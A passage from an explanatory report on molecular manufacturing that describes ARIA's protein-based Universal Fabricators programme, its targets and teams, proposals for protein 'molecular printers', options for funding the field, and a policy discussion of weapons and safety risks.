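Demand from quantum computing will therefore probably lead to further improvements in hydrogen lithography, but it gives companies little reason to develop new mechanical reactions while gases can deliver the atoms they want. Erbium, which emits light at wavelengths suited to optical fibres, may be an exception. Some researchers want to place single erbium atoms, and nobody has developed a gas that can deposit them through a hydrogen pattern. A mechanosynthesis tool that could put one erbium atom at a chosen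 site would have customers long before anyone built a molecular factory.

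## What is being tried now, and should the field be speeded up?

The most relevant new public programme is Universal Fabricators, ARIA's £50 million effort to assemble glass, filters and magnets using proteins. It belongs to the soft route and doesn't aim to build a molecular factory. Other funders have set up institutions that could take on molecular manufacturing, but so far they have chosen other subjects. One argument against speeding up the field is that a machine that could make almost anything cheaply could also make weapons.

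### Universal Fabricators

Jayapurna's *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis* starts from a trade-off between precision and quantity. Manufacturers can grow tonnes of a material from a gas or liquid, but random defects limit its performance. Chip makers can print extremely fine patterns, but only on small, flat surfaces and at great expense. Living things combine precision with quantity; sea sponges, for example, use proteins to make glass, and some bacteria use them to grow tiny magnets.

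Software such as AlphaFold can now predict how a protein folds, and chemists can design proteins with new shapes. But nobody can direct trillions of proteins to form an object big enough to hold, which Jayapurna calls the "Protein Assembly Problem". In the 2000s researchers evolved protein fragments that stuck to battery materials, but had to accept whichever fragments happened to stick. The resulting materials often had poor crystals and little long-range order, and yields were often low. Jayapurna thinks engineers can now do better by designing the surface where the protein meets the mineral.

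Errors are the main difficulty. Suppose a wrong bond is weaker than the right one by five times the thermal energy. If the parts are left to settle, about one bond in 150 will be wrong. Cells do better by using energy for extra checks, and a second, equally good check would cut the errors to about one in 22,000. Jayapurna hopes to get some of this benefit by using magnetic fields, light, sound and flowing liquid to keep the growing edge of the material in conditions where wrong bonds break more easily than right ones.

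The programme's target is a membrane larger than 200 square centimetres. If its proteins were 10 nanometres apart, it would contain about 200 trillion of them. Even one error in 22,000 would leave about nine billion out of place, assuming each protein had only one bond to get right.

ARIA's *Universal Fabricators Call for proposals* (2026) sets preliminary targets for three products:

| Product | Teams | After 18 months | After 36 months |
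|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow-core optical fibre, which carries light through air instead of glass | 4 | One piece over 1 metre long, and over 100 metres in total | Inner surface rough by less than 0.1 nanometres; light loss below 0.14 decibels per kilometre |
| Membrane that separates lithium from magnesium | 3 | One sheet over 200 square centimetres, with leakage below 0.1% of the flow | Lithium passes over 100 times as readily as magnesium |
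| Magnet without rare-earth elements | 4 | One solid piece over 1 gram, made of crystals that vary in size by about 15% | Energy product, a measure of a magnet's strength, eventually above 10 megagauss-oersteds |

These are demanding targets for proteins, but proteins that met them wouldn't always beat existing products. A loss of 0.14 decibels means about 3% of the light disappears in each kilometre. In 2025 researchers at the University of Southampton and Microsoft reported a loss of 0.091 decibels per kilometre in a hollow-core fibre drawn in the conventional way. The protein fibres would therefore need another advantage, such as a shape that conventional drawing can't produce. A magnet that met its target would be more than twice as strong as ordinary ferrite magnets but only about a fifth as strong as the best neodymium ones.

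The teams start from very different proteins. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the four fibre teams:

- CoreShell Fibre Foundry, at the University of Strathclyde, is developing reusable protein moulds.
- GENESIS, at Northumbria University, takes its inspiration from sea sponges.
- Glass Noodle, at the company Impossible Fibers, spins milk proteins.
- HollowSilk, at the University of Bath, engineers silk proteins.

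AZoM's *ARIA Backs 11 Projects with £50 m to Use Proteins as Tools* (2026) describes two of the others. S-LATTICE, at the University of Edinburgh, is making membranes from the proteins that coat many bacteria. PROTEUS, at the University of Sheffield, is growing magnetic crystals with common animal proteins, such as those in milk and wool, which are often left over from making food and cloth.

Of these six teams, CoreShell relies most clearly on computer-designed proteins, while the others start from natural proteins or imitate them. This may be sensible, since milk protein is cheaper than custom protein. But it means a successful magnet or fibre wouldn't necessarily support Jayapurna's argument about protein design.

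Five of the six also have university leaders. Jayapurna had hoped to attract contract research firms, partly because venture investors tend to push materials start-ups towards drugs or small improvements to existing products. The universities may still do the work well, but the programme will be a weaker test of whether a new type of organisation helps.

### How ARIA will judge the teams

ARIA originally set aside about £34 million for up to nine teams and held some money back for those that did well. Splitting £34 million among 11 teams gives each about £1 million a year. That would pay for about four people at a mid-sized FRO's rate of spending per person, or six if ARIA eventually spent the whole £50 million on the teams. Jayapurna's sketch of a good team had four specialists, in protein design, soft materials, mineral growth and process engineering. The teams are big enough to begin,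 but have few people to spare if one approach fails.

The first phase lasts three years, until August 2029. Teams report against milestones every quarter, and at 18 months ARIA decides which can continue. It has no quota, so all 11 could pass or all 11 could fail. Teams that miss their milestones can propose a new direction, but ARIA may end their funding early. If the phase succeeds, a second one would give teams two more years to scale up their methods with industrial partners.

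Teams will also renegotiate their final targets at the 18-month review. That lets them use what they have learned, but it could let them set easier targets. Jayapurna is therefore looking for an independent measurement partner for each product, to compare the teams and check their results. The partners won't start measuring before June 2027, about eight months before the review.

The teams will own their inventions. They have to share data and samples with the measurement partners in confidence, but ARIA doesn't require them to publish. Other researchers could therefore learn which teams failed but not why, much as they know little about the failed experiments at CBN Nano Technologies.

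### What a success would show

Universal Fabricators tests the first half of the soft route, in which molecules organise themselves into a large planned structure. Its minimum goal is to control features 10 nanometres wide in an object 1 centimetre across. A 10-nanometre cube of glass contains about 66,000 atoms, and the proteins wouldn't determine where each one went. Like metal–organic frameworks, the three products are also limited to a pattern that more or less repeats throughout.

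The most relevant measurement for molecular manufacturing would be the share of proteins that end up where they should. ARIA lists this as a goal but has no target for it, because it doesn't yet know how best to measure it. Jayapurna has asked for proposals from firms that could measure this quickly. A reliable method would help anyone working on the soft route, even if all the fibres and magnets failed.

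DNA can play only a supporting role in the programme, because ARIA wants proteins to direct the assembly. That keeps the teams focused, but it rules out projects based mainly on DNA origami, which the 2007 roadmap proposed as a framework for proteins. Another funder would have to pay for work on such frameworks.

### The molecular 3D printer

Convergent Research has published a list of gaps in science that new tools could fill. Its entry on *Nanoscale Fabrication* has three:

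- Biologists work with cells that evolved, which are messy and hard to customise, because nobody can build a cell from scratch.
- Chemists can't control exactly where atoms or groups of atoms go when they make a molecule.
- Chip factories cost billions of dollars and can't easily make small batches of devices from varied molecular parts.

The second gap is close to the original problem of molecular manufacturing. The suggested solution is "protein carpentry", which would use stiff, rod-like proteins called beta solenoids as building blocks. Chemists would assemble these into huge numbers of molecular 3D printers, each joining a small set of chemical blocks with strong bonds. The entry calls this idea riskier because nobody knows how well people can program protein assembly or whether crude early printers could help make better ones.

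Such printers would each be slow, but together they could produce useful amounts. Suppose each one weighed as much as 40,000 of its building blocks and added one block a second. Any number of printers would then make their own weight in product in about 11 hours, whereas one microscope would have made a single object too small to see. Accuracy would still matter, because if 99% of steps worked, only 37% of products with 100 blocks would be free of errors.

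The idea resembles the self-assembled devices Drexler proposed in 2015 and Christian Schafmeister's spiroligomer printer. All three use a limited set of ready-made blocks instead of single atoms, and the blocks arrive in liquid. Researchers on the soft route may therefore be closer to agreeing on a machine than the six designs from the 2023 workshop suggest. A cheap first test would be a protein device that could place either of two blocks at either of two sites on command. If no team could make one, a funder would have little reason to pay for a full printer.

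### Who might fund it?

ARIA and Convergent already have a way to create an FRO for this kind of work. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) explains that Convergent would look for bottlenecks with ARIA's programme directors, then help scientists start an organisation to remove one. Convergent hoped to launch at least one British FRO and launched two, Meridial and Echo Labs, but neither fills any of the nanofabrication gaps.

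ARIA is giving the pair a combined £21 million, according to BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026). That averages about $14 million each, less than the $20–50 million Convergent has usually looked for. It might be enough for a shared measurement tool but probably not for a molecular printer. A second group of founders was due to start in 2026, according to a Convergent Research job advertisement, *Partner, UK Partnerships & Programs*. Universal Fabricators could give them a well-defined problem, such as how to count misplaced proteins.

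Speculative Technologies, an American non-profit founded by Ben Reinhardt, is another possible sponsor. It organises DARPA-style research programmes in materials and manufacturing, and could pay several groups to try the two-block test before anyone founded an FRO.

None of the five topics for NSF's X-Labs mentions atomically precise fabrication. A new microscope tip seems to fit best under "Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging", provided the team also had a use for it in imaging. Software for protein assembly might fit under "From Sequence to Function". A machine meant only to build things atom by atom would be harder to fit under either. But in September 2026 NSF asked for ideas for more topics, which gave supporters a chance to propose atomically precise fabrication.

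### Matching the problem to the funding

Different obstacles in molecular manufacturing call for different kinds of funding. The table gives the form that the evidence favours for each.

| Bottleneck | Form of funding | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-building, such as tips that other laboratories can use | An FRO, or a contract research firm if there are enough customers | PTI's roughly tenfold gain in protein measurement; Zyvex's control system | Weak to moderate, because both produced useful tools but had no comparison group |
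| Reaction discovery | A full-time team with a patient backer, plus academic grants | CBN Nano Technologies' four reactions; University College London's success with arsenic | Weak, because each is a single case |
| Parallel hardware, such as arrays of tips | A DARPA-style programme with several teams and one target | The faster microscopes developed in Dallas | Weak, because nobody has funded a large array |
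| Design software | A dedicated team that releases its work openly | Lean's use in mathematics; Quantinuum's use of Google's free software | Moderate for software in general, weak for nanotechnology |
| Basic chemistry | Long, flexible academic grants | The study of Howard Hughes biologists; DNA origami | Moderate, because the study had a good comparison group but covered a different field |

The evidence is strongest for basic chemistry, which doesn't need a new kind of organisation. This is partly because researchers can compare hundreds of similar biologists, but have only one CBN Nano Technologies to study. The evidence therefore doesn't show that grants are better for building hardware.

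Some of the software may come from existing programmes. Open Athena (2026) announced in September that its engineers would join ARIA's research teams to build open scientific models, datasets and benchmarks on subjects including new materials. ARIA also expects to pay for some shared software for protein assembly. These tools would help the soft route much more than the hard one, because a model of proteins in water can't predict how carbon will behave on cold silicon.

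A mixed programme need not be enormous. The $150 million over ten years that Richard Jones estimated would pay for an organisation the size of a typical FRO ($7 million a year) and 16 academic groups ($500,000 a year each). The academic groups could explore new reactions while the full-time team made the best ones reliable enough for other people to use. Building large arrays could wait until the programme had a reaction worth repeating thousands of times.

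### The case for caution

In 2015 Open Philanthropy examined molecular manufacturing as a possible cause of global catastrophe. It was "highly uncertain" how to weigh the risks and benefits of faster progress, and wanted to investigate that question before funding any work to speed it up.

Open Philanthropy's main concern was weapons. A mature nanofactory could use common raw materials, make new parts on the spot and build more factories. A country, or perhaps a terrorist group, could therefore design and mass-produce weapons without a large industrial base. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Chris Phoenix, who has designed a nanofactory on paper, warned of an arms race, or of one country using force to stop another getting the technology first.

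The best-known fear is "grey goo", in which tiny machines copy themselves until they consume the Earth's resources. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this couldn't happen by accident, because someone would have to design the machines to do it. Phoenix thought somebody probably would try eventually, but both considered other weapons more likely and more urgent. Jones and Adam Marblestone thought grey goo was a distant possibility at most.

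There is also an argument for studying strategy before speeding up the technology. Nobody knows whether molecular manufacturing would make the world safer. It might give governments weapons worse than nuclear ones, or more precise weapons that they would prefer to them. It could also make computers much cheaper and so bring forward more powerful AI, which has its own risks. Waiting would allow time to study these effects. A decision to speed up might be hard to reverse, because visible progress attracts investors and rival governments, and publicity about military uses could start an arms race.

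A few researchers could meanwhile work out which advances would be warning signs, what rules governments would need and whether some tools would mainly help defenders. Open Philanthropy doubted that policy research would achieve much before experts agreed on whether the technology was feasible. But there is little reason to wait for agreement when three researchers might cost about $1 million a year, a small fraction of what CBN Nano Technologies planned to spend.

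### How strong is the case for waiting?

If molecular manufacturing worked as Drexler hopes, it would make many goods cheaper and improve computers, materials and medicine. Delay would therefore also do harm, including to patients whom better medicine could have helped. Doubts about whether the technology is possible apply equally to these benefits and to the dangers, so they don't favour either speeding the field up or slowing it down.

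A stronger reply is that the technology is still far from dangerous. CBN Nano Technologies' largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, and each tool molecule works only once. Such a machine can't make a drone, let alone another machine like itself. In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix thought a technology powerful enough to be dangerous might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to build it. The other three experts Open Philanthropy consulted expected it to take longer. CBN's planned budget was substantial, and its results fit the slower forecast better, although there is still no agreement on how to build it. Open Philanthropy's assessment is now 11 years old, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable one that covers the 2026 experiments.

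The experts also thought that dangerous capabilities were extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless someone developed them in secret. Private projects can keep much of their work to themselves. For example, outsiders knew CBN Nano Technologies' planned budget by 2019, but the company published no experiments until 2025. Those experiments were harmless, but outsiders couldn't have known that in advance. AI could also shorten the warning period by helping researchers design molecules, though they would still have to build and test the hardware.

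This is a reason to prefer public programmes, which can publish their goals, let outsiders test the results and stop work that becomes dangerous. ARIA does some of this. But public money doesn't guarantee openness, as ARIA's rules on inventions show, and DARPA exists to develop military technology. An FRO would publish more, but then anyone could use its tools, including people who wanted to make weapons.

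Drexler suggested designing factories that could make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. That would help with factories sold to the public, but it wouldn't restrain a government that could build its own.

The projects under way add very little to these risks. Protein magnets, better microscope tips and more accurate placement of phosphorus would be useful even if nobody ever built a molecular factory, and none of them lets a machine copy itself. The risk would rise sharply if a machine could make most of its own working parts, or if one design could quickly make many unrelated products. A funder could require in its contracts that work stop for an outside safety review at either point, just as it already sets milestones for success.
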